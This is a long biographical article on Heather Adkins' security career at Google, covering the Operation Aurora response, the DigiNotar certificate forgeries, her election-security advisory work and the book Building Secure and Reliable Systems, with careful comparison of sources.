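# Heather Adkins: A Career in Security at Google, 2002 to 2026

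## From a hacked internet provider to Google's first security team (to 2009)

Heather Adkins is a computer security specialist who joined Google in 2002 and helped start its security team. The company blog's author page, *Heather Adkins, VP, Security Engineering*, currently lists her as a vice president. She worked on the response to Operation Aurora, the intrusion into Google's network in 2009–2010, and co-wrote *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020). She has spoken for Google in the press since at least January 2007 and gives interviews fairly often, so her career is easier to follow than most in security, where the work is largely confidential. However, nearly all the detail comes from Adkins or Google.

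### Basic terms

Incident response means detecting an intrusion, working out what the intruder touched, removing the intruder and restoring the systems. In Google's *Decrypted* (2020), Adkins describes it as the function that "looks for hackers and kicks them out of the network". Engineers fix ordinary faults as fast as they can, but a hasty fix during an intrusion can alert the intruder while other machines are still open to attack. In *The One With Heather Adkins*, a Google podcast episode from November 2025, Adkins compares responding to an intruder to a game of chess. Her priority is to first establish, quickly, where the attack began and which machines and data the attacker may have touched, so that the team can cut off all of the attacker's access at once. She also keeps security incidents out of the tool that Google's staff use to track outages, since the intruder might be reading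 it.

Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. In *Q&A* (Naraine, 2021), Adkins says that for a very long time, every computer on a standard Windows office network trusted every other. In her example, an employee clicks on a bad link, and the attacker takes over that laptop and can then reach the other computers in the office.

In the same interview Adkins explains site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's discipline of having software engineers keep large services running. A traditional administrator installs and monitors what developers have built. Google decided that its systems had become too complex for that, and wanted people who could also fix bugs in the code and improve how new versions are released. Google's SRE and security staff use the same framework for managing incidents, and both hold a "blameless postmortem"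 afterward, a review meant to find causes rather than someone to punish.

In November 2006 a researcher, Debasis Mohanty, found a weakness in AdWords, the advertising system that brought in most of Google's money. According to InternetNews' *Google Fixes Adwords Security Flaw* (2006), he could have published it immediately as a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has issued a fix. Instead, he reported it to Google on 20 November. Google confirmed it the next day, and the details came out in mid-December, after the repair.

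### The break-in at the internet provider

Adkins studied biology at a university in Northern California, according to *How Google Builds Its World Class Security Team* (Braue, 2021). Avast (2021), a security software company that interviewed her for its podcast, specifies that she studied marine biology at Humboldt. As a student, she took a job at a small internet service provider, where someone broke into the company's Unix servers.

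Adkins has told the story several times since. In *How a data hack led Heather Adkins to her career* (Neagle, 2019), published on Google's blog, she says that most people who get hacked for the first time feel helpless and afraid, as if a burglar had been in the house, but that she was curious about how the attackers had managed it and what they knew that she didn't. A year later, again for Google, she said she had felt excited and not at all afraid. She told Braue that the break-in was "super exciting" and that she decided there and then to spend her life keeping people from getting hacked.

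The versions agree on the main points, but they all come from Adkins herself, some two decades after the event. She does not name the provider in any of them, or explain how the attackers got in and what they did once inside. Braue describes her as scrambling to respond, so she seems to have had some part in the clean-up, though how large a part is unknown.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance*, an interview published in December 2024 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, Adkins says she has worked on security in some form for more than 25 years. She therefore started no later than 1999, more than two years before she joined Google, and the break-in presumably happened by then too. According to Avast, her new interest drew her down to Silicon Valley in the years before Google, but Avast does not name an employer there.

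### Joining Google in 2002

Adkins told IST that she had been at Google for 22 and a half years, so she arrived around the spring of 2002. Braue writes that Google headhunted her, while Avast writes that someone referred her. Neither quotes her on this point, and both accounts could be true, since recruiters often call people whom employees have referred.

Adkins said on Google's podcast that the company had two products at the time, without naming them. Gmail did not exist yet, as she pointed out to Neagle, so Google had no store of private mail to protect.

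Her first role at Google is less clear. Google's *About the Editors*, the biography printed with the 2020 book, credits her with an "extensive background in systems and network administration", without naming an employer or dates. She may have begun at Google as a systems administrator, but the phrase could equally describe her job at the internet provider. She told Naraine that she had held just about every security role one could imagine at Google, which suggests that she worked in security from early on but doesn't establish what she did first. No first-hand source describes her as a systems administrator at Google or gives another title for 2002.

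### The founding of the security team

The description of Adkins as a "founding member" is better supported, up to a point. Google's biographies of her use the phrase repeatedly, and she told Neagle she was "one of the founding members". Neither Google nor Adkins says when the team was formed or names the other founders. If she was there at the start, the team can't be older than her arrival in 2002, but it could be younger by a year or more. She adds that Google was already committed to security before she came, so somebody was presumably doing such work, perhaps alongside another job.

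Chris Evans is the first colleague whom a dated document places on the team. He signed *Auditing open source software* (Evans, 2007) as a member of the Security Team in October 2007. He may have been a founder or may have joined in 2006, and the signature does not show which. There is no head count for the early years, but O'Reilly's *Heather Adkins*, a biography from about 2016, puts the team in the hundreds by then. Few women worked in the profession when Adkins entered it, and she told Neagle that she knew maybe five.

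The team's first attackers were mostly crude. Adkins told IST that the internet of 2002 was still "intimate", and the people who ran the big networks met regularly. Most of the threats were denial-of-service attacks, with a little hacking. She thinks the underlying weaknesses have hardly changed since. Programs still suffer from buffer overflows, in which input spills past the memory set aside for it, and websites from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted site to run hostile code in a visitor's browser. In her view, attacks are now more numerous and more damaging, and the people behind them are more serious.

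### The ski-trip attack

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a website more traffic than it can handle, so ordinary visitors can't get through. Adkins said on Google's podcast that the company's first major attack of this kind came while most of the company was skiing.

Google used to take its whole staff on a ski trip each winter, and a few people stayed behind to keep the website up. Adkins stayed that year, along with a site reliability engineer who was still at Google in 2025 and a handful of others. When the attack came, they had plenty of evidence but no good way to analyze it. They had a large number of packets, the small blocks of data that make up internet traffic, each carrying a sender's address and a destination. Individual packets look much the same in an attack as in ordinary heavy traffic. It is more useful to know where most of the traffic comes from, but finding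 out requires sorting an enormous number of records.

They had no ready-made tool for the job, so they wrote Python scripts to process the packet data and trace the sources. Adkins remembers a couple of days of nothing but Python and logs. Almost all the effort went into understanding the data, which they had to do before anyone could decide how to respond. Adkins says Google later built a more systematic defence against this class of attack, but she does not describe it.

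She calls this the first security incident at Google, which probably means the first one she was part of. She doesn't say what year it happened, whether the site went down, or who was behind the traffic. Since she joined in the spring of 2002, it can't have been earlier than the winter of 2002–03. She told the story more than twenty years later to argue that a language model could now do the tedious sorting in seconds, which would naturally lead her to dwell on the scripts. The outline is plausible, and it matches what she had told IST a year earlier about the threats of the time. The incident also shows how security and site reliability overlap, because a hostile person had caused what looked from the outside like an ordinary outage.

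### Finding flaws before attackers do

Security assurance means checking software for weaknesses by reviewing designs, reading code and testing, ideally before release. InfoconDB's *Heather Adkins*, a conference speaker's biography, credits Adkins with developing Google's first security assurance programs. It gives no dates or program names and doesn't describe what the programs required of Google's developers. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so it hardly counts as independent confirmation.

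Evans' article shows that by 2007 the team was looking for flaws in open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse, and getting them fixed. Evans found one in Sun's JDK, the standard kit for writing Java programs, in the part that reads colour information from image files. Most earlier bugs in the JDK had required the victim to run a hostile program, but this one needed only a malicious picture. Evans also wanted to sort such bugs by type to see which kinds kept coming back. The article does not mention Adkins' part in this work.

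She does appear in a January 2007 press report, InternetNews' *Google on Security Alert*, about a flaw that could have exposed Gmail users' contact lists. Someone told Google about it over the New Year holiday. The flaw was in how several products served data in JSON, a text format that web pages can read as JavaScript. With flaws of this type, a hostile page can request the data while the victim is logged in and read the response. Adkins said in a statement that her colleagues had fixed the first affected product, Google Video, within a few hours. After a second report that other products had the same problem, they fixed those within 24 hours. As far as Google knew, nobody had exploited the flaw.

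The times come from Google itself. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, wrote on his blog that staff corrected the code at once for some products and blocked the affected addresses for others until the next software update. Because the faulty code ran on Google's servers, users didn't have to install a fix. The first fix seems to have been too narrow, since it took a second report to reveal the other affected products.

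Adkins used the occasion to ask outside researchers for "responsible disclosure", which meant telling the maker about a flaw first and allowing ample time for a fix before publishing. Companies have an interest in that arrangement because it spares them embarrassment as well as attacks. Mohanty had disclosed the AdWords flaw this way a few weeks earlier.

### "Not ready"

Speaking to Braue in 2021 about Google's leadership in the early years, herself included, Adkins said "we were… not ready". She was talking about resilience more than technology. She concluded that a team has to admit in advance that it will make mistakes and commit to repairing the results.

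This admission seems slightly at odds with her other recollections. She told IST that Google's leaders had taken an interest in security from the beginning and sometimes pushed her team faster than it wanted to go, and she told Naraine that she had never had trouble getting resources. Both accounts can be true, because a company can fund a security team and listen to it without having much experience of being attacked. A few people with home-made scripts during a ski trip would be consistent with that. The admission deserves more weight than the praise because it counts against her and her employer.

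### Job titles up to 2009

Adkins's earliest dated title is information security manager, in the January 2007 report. The sources conflict about the end of the decade. *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, Literary Hub's excerpt from a 2021 book by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, describes Adkins as director of the information security team in December 2009, managing a mostly male group of engineers and reporting to Eric Grosse. But Adkins (2011) signed *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks*, a post on Google's security blog, as "Information Security Manager". A signature from the time is better evidence than a description written a decade later, and Perlroth may have used "director" loosely or taken it from a later business card. Adkins was most likely running the team at the end of 2009 but still had the title of manager.

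## The Operation Aurora intrusion and Adkins' part in the response (2009–2010)

In December 2009, intruders whom Google traced to China broke into its corporate network, stole intellectual property and looked for the mail of Chinese human rights activists. Adkins helped run the investigation under Eric Grosse. The antivirus company McAfee named the intrusion Operation Aurora. According to Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, the name came from a folder where the attackers had kept their software.

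Most of the detail comes from Nicole Perlroth, who spoke to Adkins, Grosse and others years after the events for the book that Literary Hub excerpts. Two shorter accounts help to check hers. *Inside Google's China Misfortune* (Levy, 2011), an excerpt from a history of Google, appeared ten years before her book. Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022) summarizes "Hacking Google", a six-part series in which the company tells its own version.

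### The alarm

According to Android Authority, the alarm went off on 14 December 2009, a Monday, which matches the weekday Perlroth gives. Google had just installed tripwires, automatic alarms for odd behavior on its network, and they were going off all the time, nearly always for a harmless reason such as an engineer visiting a poker site. The intern watching the screen that afternoon assumed that another intern had wandered into the wrong part of the network. By about four o'clock he could see activity jumping in and out of employees' computers at great speed, and he called Adkins over as she was leaving for the day. "We weren't trained to think about spies," she later recalled.

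Over dinner the intern described the activity to Grosse and several other engineers. They thought someone was taking a first look around, perhaps an employee seeking salary records. Nobody suggested a foreign government. Overnight in California, Morgan Marquis-Boire continued to follow the activity from Google's Zurich office. He saw someone opening systems that didn't fit any normal employee's work, concluded that Google was under attack and reported back to Mountain View.

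The whole security team knew by ten on Tuesday morning. The activity stopped that afternoon and resumed in the evening, so the engineers suspected that the intruder was in another time zone. Beijing is 16 hours ahead of California in December, so evening in Mountain View is late morning there. The timing fits office hours in China, but also in much of East Asia.

Perlroth's interviews are the only source for the intern, the dinner and the Zurich handover. Android Authority's account begins differently, with Adkins and colleagues noticing a suspicious message to an employee. In Perlroth's version, the investigators found that message days later by working backward from infected machines. Levy writes that Google's monitoring system detected the break-in, which favors Perlroth's order of events.

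### The link sent to the Beijing office

By midweek Google had called Mandiant, a Virginia firm that companies hired after break-ins, and its investigators arrived the next day. They asked for everything at once, including firewall and web logs, emails and chats. Kevin Mandia, the firm's founder, calls this first session "Upchuck Hour". Meanwhile, Google's own investigators were asking employees around the world why their computers had opened particular files. By the end of that day they had ruled out an insider.

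Mandiant's team then found that several employees in Beijing with infected machines had been using an outside Microsoft chat service, and that each had clicked on a link that came with the same abusive three-word message. The link led to a website hosted in Taiwan, where a script used a zero-day in Internet Explorer to install encrypted malware. The attack worked even on a fully updated browser and required nothing from the employees after the click.

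Perlroth is the only source for Mandiant's visit, the wording of the message and the server in Taiwan. The rest has better support. Infowarrior's *Google Hack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details*, a mailing list's copy of a January 2010 news report, confirms the Internet Explorer flaw, and the podcast Malicious Life also says the link arrived through Microsoft's chat program. Rhysider instead describes carefully forged emails that seemed to come from a colleague, but he may be describing the group's attacks on other companies. Stamos (2010), in *"Aurora" Response Recommendations*, a paper for the security firm iSEC Partners, found that the attackers preferred social networks and chat, and that many infected machines were in overseas offices. Stamos had investigated the attack with several victims within weeks of the disclosure, so chat is the more likely route at Google.

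According to Stamos, the attackers usually then moved from the first machine toward the central directory of a company's Windows network, which holds its accounts and passwords. Once they had cracked some of those passwords, they could log in from outside like ordinary employees. Stamos does not say which victims the firm worked with, so Google's case may have differed in some steps, but the pattern fits the intern's observation of someone moving quickly between employees' computers.

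### What the intruders took

Google has said little about the theft. Its public statement, *A new approach to China* (2010), refers only to "intellectual property". Rhysider says the attackers took source code, possibly for the Chrome browser. In April 2010 the New York Times reported that they had also reached Google's password system, code-named Gaia, which let users sign in once for email and business applications. Prince (2010), in *Google Password System Hit in Cyber-attack, Report Says*, relayed this as a newly leaked detail.

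The sources conflict about how much of the activists' information the intruders obtained. Google said that reaching the activists' mail was a primary goal of the attack and that the attempt had mostly failed. According to Google, the intruders got into two accounts and saw subject lines and account details such as the date of creation, but no message text. Levy writes that they obtained the activists' contacts, plans and most private information.

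Levy probably conflated two findings. In the same statement, Google said outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China. It called this independent of the attack and thought the outsiders had most likely stolen passwords or infected the users' computers. Outsiders did get activists' private mail, then, but according to Google they did not get it through the attack. No outside party has published evidence to check the figure of two accounts.

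One unproven claim is that the intruders looked into Gmail by exploiting a system Google had built to answer search warrants. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, stated this in an essay but later called it a "rumor" in *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google* (2010). Rhysider adds that the accounts were all under US court orders, but doesn't say how he knows.

### The war room

Grosse and Adkins set up the investigation in a small conference room overlooking a former naval airfield. The team soon expanded into a second, larger room, then a third, and finally an empty building across the campus. Perlroth writes that about 250 people were working on the investigation by then. No other source gives a number, but Levy also describes an entire Google facility full of security engineers and policy lawyers, and Android Authority reports that the war room grew from one room to a whole building.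 Google brought in its security experts from around the world, and they pulled hard drives from machines across the campus to examine them.

Google was also short of people who had dealt with spies. Perlroth writes that Grosse and Adkins drew engineers from every part of the company and told them to recruit any friends with security experience. The company hired from competitors, from Australia and from Fort Meade, the Maryland base of the National Security Agency (NSA), and offered signing bonuses of $100,000 on the spot. The bonuses appear only in her account. A participant seems unlikely to have invented them, but $100,000 may have been the maximum, later misremembered as the standard offer.

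Adkins worked through Christmas and had trouble getting her staff to go home. "When the building is on fire, it's hard to keep the firefighters away," she told Perlroth. She also remembered seeing a utility worker climb out of a manhole near the campus and thinking he was there to tap Google's cables. Engineers in Zurich worried about their safety on the way home at night. Because all of this was secret, employees could not tell their families why they had canceled their holidays.

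To get the intruders out, Google finally cut all its employees off the network and reset every password, according to Android Authority's account of the documentary. The account gives no date. This matches the approach Adkins has since recommended, which is to remove all of an attacker's access at once.

### Disclosure and the change of policy in China

Google had run a censored search engine for China, Google.cn, since January 2006. Its executives had argued about it for years, and the intrusion reopened the argument. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, visited the war room regularly and wanted to stop censoring. Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, thought Google should continue. Larry Page, the other co-founder, sided with Brin, and Levy dates the decision to stop censoring to 10 January 2010. The Wall Street Journal (2010) confirms the split, and Brin told the paper that the attack was the "straw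 that broke the camel's back".

Two days later Google published its statement, under the name of its chief legal officer, David Drummond. It disclosed the theft and said Google would no longer censor results on Google.cn, even if that meant closing the site and its offices in China. Staff in China had no warning, and many learned of the statement when colleagues woke them. In March Google began sending mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong.

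On the afternoon of the alarm, Adkins was in a meeting about China until shortly before the intern called her over, so she was at least familiar with the company's troubles there, but no source describes her taking part in the debate over censorship. Her team supplied the findings, and the executives decided how to respond.

### How many companies

Google's statement counted "at least twenty other large companies" among the targets. Higher figures soon followed:

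| Source | Count |
|---|---|
| Google, 12 January 2010 | At least 20 other large companies |
| Citizen Lab's *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*, a press report from the same week | At least 34 corporations, according to independent researchers |
| Stamos, 17 February 2010 | Over 30 other companies that Google notified; over 100 possibly targeted |
| Rhysider, citing unnamed reports | As many as 200 |

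Some of these figures are compatible. Google gave its figure as a minimum and was still notifying companies when it published. Attackers can also target a company without getting in. Stamos warns that it was hard to tell how closely the attackers behind the larger count were related to those who attacked Google. A total in the thirties is reasonably well supported, and anything above a hundred probably includes other campaigns. Adobe, one of the few victims that identified themselves, went public minutes after Google did.

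### Who was behind it

Google said in its statement that the attack originated in China, but it did not accuse the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry rejected the blame as unacceptable and said the country controlled the internet according to law. Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, called the allegations very serious.

The case against the Chinese state is circumstantial but fairly strong. The intruders wanted the mail of people whom Beijing regarded as opponents, and they had the resources to use a zero-day exploit to get it. According to Rhysider, researchers traced the attacks to two Chinese schools and found code in the malware that was used only in China. He acknowledges that the attackers may just have routed their traffic through the schools. Security companies later linked the group to other intrusions. Symantec named it Elderwood, and CrowdStrike named it Sneaky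 Panda.

Perlroth goes further and identifies the intruders as a group under contract to the Chinese government, which Mandiant had encountered before and which the NSA tracked under the classified name Legion Yankee. She adds that China's Ministry of State Security used freelance hackers so that the government could deny involvement. She cites no document for this, and it would be hard for an outsider to verify.

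### The "hack-back"

After Google disclosed the intrusion, a member of defense contractor Lockheed Martin's incident response team wrote an op-ed for SANS, a security training organization. He praised Google for going public, which he thought took courage whatever the motive. But he criticized the company for its reported "hack-back", which involved entering the attackers' systems to gather proof that they were in mainland China.

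He thought that such proof rarely exists, so Google had taken a large risk for a small chance of success. The legality of Google's action was doubtful, and its staff might have downloaded data that the attackers had stolen from other companies. Google's action also revealed to the attackers which of their tools and accounts it had discovered. The attackers could then change these, and other victims watching for the same signs would lose track of them.

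The last objection is the most serious, because Adkins herself warns against alerting an intruder too early. But the op-ed's writer admitted he did not have all the details, and Google's statement does not mention a hack-back. If it happened, nothing on record shows who approved it or whether Adkins took part.

The same writer objected to calling Aurora a turning point. Defense companies had been reporting attacks of this kind for at least five years, he wrote, and the antivirus industry had ignored them. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, the 2022 post in which Adkins introduced the documentary series, calls the attack "a watershed moment". Its specific claim, that no company like Google had publicly acknowledged an attack of this size before, is narrower and compatible with his account.

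### Did Adkins lead the response?

Adkins certainly had a central part in the response, but saying she led it is too simple. Perlroth identifies Grosse as "Adkins's boss" and vice president of security engineering, and describes the two of them receiving Mandiant and recruiting staff together. The strongest support for saying Adkins led the response is Perlroth's statement that she was "managing the digital investigation of a lifetime", but Perlroth's account draws partly on interviews with Adkins.

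Levy supports part of this, though he does not say who ran the war room. He calls her Google's information security manager, the title she used in her signature in 2011, and writes that just before Christmas she learned she would miss her annual internal goal, "don't get hacked". The company evidently held her responsible for keeping intruders out.

Google has never specified Adkins' role in the response. Its 2010 statement names nobody from the security team, its 2022 post doesn't identify who was in charge, and its current biography of Adkins lists incident response and breach recovery among her specialties without mentioning Aurora. Android Authority credits the discovery to Adkins "and others", and calls her a vice president, the title she held in 2022. Rhysider's account of the intrusion doesn't mention her. It seems that she managed the technical investigation jointly with Grosse, who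 outranked her, while the founders and Schmidt decided the company's public response.

### What Google changed afterward

Google said in its January 2010 statement that it had already used what it had learned to improve its infrastructure, but did not explain how. In the 2022 post, it described "a complete overhaul" of its security team, strategy and technology after Aurora, with billions of dollars in new investment. The documentary links the attack directly to the Threat Analysis Group, a new team that began soon afterward and tracks hostile groups and their methods.

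The best-known change is BeyondCorp, Google's version of zero trust, which checks the user and the device on each request, whether or not the request comes from inside the office network. In The Next Web's *Google's CIO explains the challenge of keeping data secure* (2013), Ben Fried, then Google's chief information officer, described the old arrangement as a "crunchy shell and soft inside". Google had given employees access just because their computers had an address on the private network.

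Suppose an engineer wants to open an internal list of software bugs. Under the old design, her laptop gets an office network address when she is at her desk, and the list opens. At home, she first types a password into a VPN, an encrypted connection that puts her laptop on the office network. But an intruder who has taken over her laptop or stolen her password can also open the list, and can then try every other machine on the network.

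Under BeyondCorp, the bug list is on the public internet, and she reaches it the same way from her desk or a café. She must prove who she is with a password and a security key (a small physical device). The system also checks that her laptop is known to Google and in good order. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues explain in a 2016 paper on the design that these facts about the user and device determine a "tier" of access. If her tier is high enough, she gets access only to the bug list, because other applications require their own checks.

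This would not have prevented the first infection in Beijing. A zero-day works even on a well-maintained laptop, and the intruder could then have used whatever that employee was allowed to use. But it would have made spreading to other systems much harder, because being on the network would no longer have given access to them. It also addresses stolen VPN passwords, and Stamos found that the Aurora attackers tended to return through a victim's own VPN. Adkins told Naraine in 2021 that VPNs protect traffic from eavesdroppers, but that extending the corporate network into thousands of homes was "probably not the wisest of choices". In 2025 she said on Google's podcast that a hardened perimeter still has value.

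The evidence that Aurora caused BeyondCorp is fairly thin. The BeyondCorp website's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* states that Google began the work in response to the attack, but the site does not appear to be Google's own. Ellis (2019), in *9 Years After*, similarly links Aurora to the wider industry's adoption of zero trust. Within Google, Ward and Beyer (2014) gave broader reasons in *BeyondCorp*, the first paper on the system. They argue that an attacker who gets past a firewall can fairly easily reach everything behind it, and that mobile devices and cloud services were making the boundary harder to defend. Google's product page, *A new approach to enterprise security*, gives the original aim as letting employees work from untrusted networks without a VPN. The attack probably gave urgency and money to a change that Google had other reasons to make.

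The timing is consistent with that. In May 2021, Adkins told Naraine that "it took Google 10 years" because the company had to invent much of the technology as it went. That would put the start of the work around 2011, though she may have been rounding and did not mention Aurora in that answer. She named BeyondCorp among the things she was proud that Google had built for itself and then shared. The 2014 and 2016 papers list other authors, mostly managers in site reliability and engineering, and no source credits her with the design.

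## Later incidents, election security and the book (2011–2021)

### The forged DigiNotar certificates

On 29 August 2011, Google warned that someone was intercepting encrypted connections to its services, mostly in Iran. Adkins signed the notice. Google's blog now shows "Anonymous" in place of her name, but the news agency AFP attributed the wording to her in *Google advises Iran users to change passwords* (2011).

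When a browser opens Gmail, the server presents a certificate, a small file stating that the server belongs to Google. The browser accepts the file if a company it trusts, called a certificate authority, has signed it. DigiNotar, a Dutch firm, was one of these authorities, and browsers would normally accept its signature for any website. Someone with a forged Google certificate and control of part of the network, for example at an internet provider, could therefore put a machine between Gmail and its users. The user's browser would set up its encrypted connection with that machine, which could read everything before passing it on to Google, and the user would see nothing unusual.

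Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, reported on the investigation by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT and counted 531 forged certificates for Google, Facebook, the CIA and many others. DigiNotar's staff had found and revoked several batches in July, but its system had no record of the Google certificate that later turned up in Iran. Browsers often check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid, so DigiNotar's logs recorded requests from browsers that had encountered this one. Between 4 and 29 August, these requests came from about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Whoever intercepted the traffic could also copy the cookie that keeps a user signed in and use it later to read stored mail.

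Prins found that all of DigiNotar's certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so one weak password gave access to all of them. Stamos had described much the same route through the networks of Aurora's victims.

Chrome recognized the forgery and displayed a warning. Claburn (2011) reported in *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity* that a Gmail user calling himself "Alibo", who said he lived in Iran, raised the alarm by posting the warning on a Google help forum. Google first planned to disable DigiNotar in Chrome while investigations continued, then decided on 3 September to reject every certificate authority DigiNotar operated. A few days later Eric Grosse, still vice president of security engineering, advised all users in Iran to take steps such as changing their passwords.

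The notice recommended keeping browsers up to date. Several readers who said they were in Iran replied under it that US export rules kept them from downloading Chrome and that Google did not offer them two-step verification. Adkins clearly spoke for Google in this case, but her part in the technical work is unknown.

### Election security

According to InfoconDB's biography, Adkins "volunteered to respond to threats facing the US Presidential election" in 2016. The biography is the only source for this claim, and it doesn't specify whether she helped a campaign, a party or election officials.

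Her election work from 2017 is much better documented. In July 2017, Harvard's Belfer Center launched the Defending Digital Democracy Project to help campaigns and election offices protect themselves against hacking and disinformation. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon chief of staff, ran it with Robby Mook and Matt Rhoades, who had managed the presidential campaigns of Hillary Clinton and Mitt Romney. The center's *Defending Digital Democracy Project Aims to Protect Election Integrity* names Adkins as a member of the team, along with Alex Stamos, by then Facebook's chief security officer.

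The project's first guide, "The Cybersecurity Campaign Playbook", appeared in November 2017. Debora Plunkett, formerly of the National Security Agency, led the work, and Adkins was one of many contributors. The guide was for campaign workers without technical training. Belfer Center's *New Harvard Playbook Outlines Cybersecurity Essentials for Campaigns* summarizes its main advice:

- train the staff, because human error causes most breaches
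- use a commercial cloud service instead of setting up your own systems
- require a second proof of identity, besides the password, for every important account
- choose long passwords over short ones full of symbols
- decide in advance whom to call after a break-in

Google sells cloud services, so it stood to gain from the second item. The advice was still sensible for an organization that exists for a year or two and has no security staff.

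In 2018 the project added three guides for state and local election officials. Adkins sat on the senior advisory group for at least one of them, the Belfer Center's *Election Cyber Incident Communications Plan Template*, which covers communicating with the public during an attack. Its writers, Siobhan Gorman and Shannon Cortez, advise officials to avoid guessing who is responsible and to correct rumors without repeating them, for example by answering claims of hours-long waits at the polls with an announcement that the lines are short and moving. The team thanks Adkins among those "without whom this plan would not have been possible". The others include two foundations and the Belfer family, so she may have arranged support from Google as well as giving advice.

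The project also ran simulated attacks. In a March 2018 exercise, more than 160 officials from 38 states worked against the clock while the organizers kept adding new problems, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Political rivals join forces to protect America's elections*. Adkins advised officials at one of the project's training events and warned that Russia had shown what was possible, and that other countries and even criminals would be tempted to try it.

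According to the Belfer Center, the secretaries of state of Kentucky, a Democrat, and West Virginia, a Republican, emailed the campaign playbook to their states' candidates in January 2018. The center also counted 44 states that had actively worked with the project. This doesn't show whether the guides made any campaign or county harder to attack.

Some catalogues make Adkins' part look larger than it was. One entry for the Indian edition of *The Cybersecurity Campaign Playbook* credits the Belfer Center and "Heather Adkins et al.", but her name comes first alphabetically among the contributors. The European edition, Monsky (2018), also lists her first among the contributors, while its special thanks go to Plunkett for leading the project and to Harrison Monsky for writing the text.

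### Who made the book

The same caution applies to *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Adkins' best-known publication. O'Reilly published the 555-page book in March 2020, and Google released the free edition on 8 April, according to the online text (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Adkins later joked that the first weeks of a pandemic were a poor time to advertise a book.

Google's biographies of the six named editors show the mix of trades behind it:

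| Editor | Work at Google in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Heather Adkins | Senior director of information security |
| Betsy Beyer | Technical writer for SRE, and co-author of Google's two earlier books on it |
| Paul Blankinship | Manager of the technical writers for security and privacy |
| Piotr Lewandowski | Site reliability engineer and technical lead for production security |
| Ana Oprea | Specialist in security, SRE and infrastructure planning |
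| Adam Stubblefield | Distinguished engineer and technical lead for security |

The authors' names are again in alphabetical order. Google's *Preface* credits Oprea with having the idea for the book, winning over the leaders of the security and SRE teams, and organizing the work. Adkins reviewed the text and worked on material that the editors left out. Grosse, her boss during Aurora, advised on the book's direction as an outside reviewer.

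Adkins said on Google's podcast in 2025 that "about 100 of us" wrote the book. The acknowledgments in the preface cover about 150 people in more than ten offices, including reviewers and legal and marketing staff, so the two figures are probably compatible. Every chapter has more than one author. Adkins said the team paired a reliability expert with a security expert, and that the writers had to argue in each chapter why its topic mattered to both fields.

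The book's 21 chapters move from system design through coding and daily operation to organizational culture. Several deal with problems Adkins had already met at Google. Judging by the headings in Google's *Table of Contents*, the chapter on crisis management covers secrecy, handovers between shifts and morale, all of which had been difficult during Aurora. The chapter on recovery covers isolating infected machines, rebuilding them and replacing passwords and keys. Another chapter is a case study of how Google built its own certificate authority.

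The chapter on denial-of-service attacks covers "self-inflicted attacks". If a service fails briefly, millions of apps may try to reconnect at the same moment and flood it again. This surge is hard to distinguish from hostile traffic, and some of the same defences work against both.

### One safeguard for mistakes and sabotage

Adkins said on the podcast that working on the book made her notice that her field and SRE at Google often had very similar solutions. Her field had studied how to stop employees from doing harm on purpose, and SRE had studied how to stop them from doing it by accident. She gave the example of a wrong integer in a configuration file, which lists the settings a program reads when it starts. That integer can take down a website whether an engineer entered it deliberately or by mistake.

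Suppose the setting limits how many requests each server will handle at once, and an engineer changes it from 5000 to 50. The servers start turning visitors away, and the site is effectively down. Nobody can tell from the file alone whether the engineer was careless or wanted revenge.

Now suppose that a colleague must approve every change before it takes effect. The colleague sees the old number beside the new one and asks why two zeros are missing. An engineer who made an honest mistake will correct it, while a saboteur has to give up, invent a reason or find an accomplice. The system also records who proposed the change and who approved it. The reviewer doesn't need to suspect anyone, which makes the rule easier to live with than one openly aimed at saboteurs.

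The safeguard is weaker against sabotage than against typing errors, because a saboteur can hide the bad number among forty harmless changes or send it to the colleague who approves everything. An automatic check that rejects any limit below 1000 would catch the typo, but an insider who knows the rule could enter 1001. Review also protects only the settings that go through it. The book's chapter on deploying code therefore recommends treating configuration as code, so that a changed number gets the same scrutiny as a changed program.

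When a site is down, waiting for a reviewer prolongs the outage. The book therefore covers "breakglass" mechanisms, which let an engineer bypass a control in an emergency. A saboteur could use the same bypass, so someone has to check afterward who used it and why.

### When to cut off an intruder

The two fields have less in common once something has gone wrong, because an intruder, unlike a bad setting, reacts to what the defenders do. Adkins told the podcast that people in her field have long debated when to act: "when you find the hacker, when do you turn them off?"

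Suppose an intruder controls a laptop and two servers, and the security team has found only the laptop. If the team wipes it immediately, he knows he has been noticed and can change his tools and carry on from the servers. Watching him for another day may lead the team to the servers, so that it can shut him out of all three machines at once, but it also gives him another day to copy data.

Adkins says there is "no easy calculation", especially when the defenders don't know how the attacker is thinking. Steve McGhee, one of the hosts, compared the problem to one faced by wartime codebreakers, who could not act on every message they read without revealing they had broken the code. She agreed, and said armies have studied the question for thousands of years. She wants teams to build their tracing tools before an incident, since a team that can quickly map an intruder's path doesn't have to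 leave the intruder on the network for long.

This seems to conflict with what she told Naraine in 2021. Google, she said, tried to be able to rebuild any computer within a couple of hours, and if an employee clicked on a bad link, it could reinstall the machine immediately. The difference probably depends on what the attacker can reach. In the 2021 example, the attackers are "trapped" on one machine, so the team has no wider path to map and no reason to wait. Watching makes sense when the intruder may already have moved to other machines. A network that prevents lateral movement would spare the team much of this dilemma.

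Keeping security incidents out of the shared outage tool also has a drawback. Adkins acknowledged that the tools are still somewhat fragmented, and she would settle for each team being able to use the other's tools without feeling lost.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Adkins told Naraine that she likes any solution that "completely eliminates classes of vulnerabilities". She thinks specialists should build systems that prevent a type of bug by default instead of auditing code line by line to find it.

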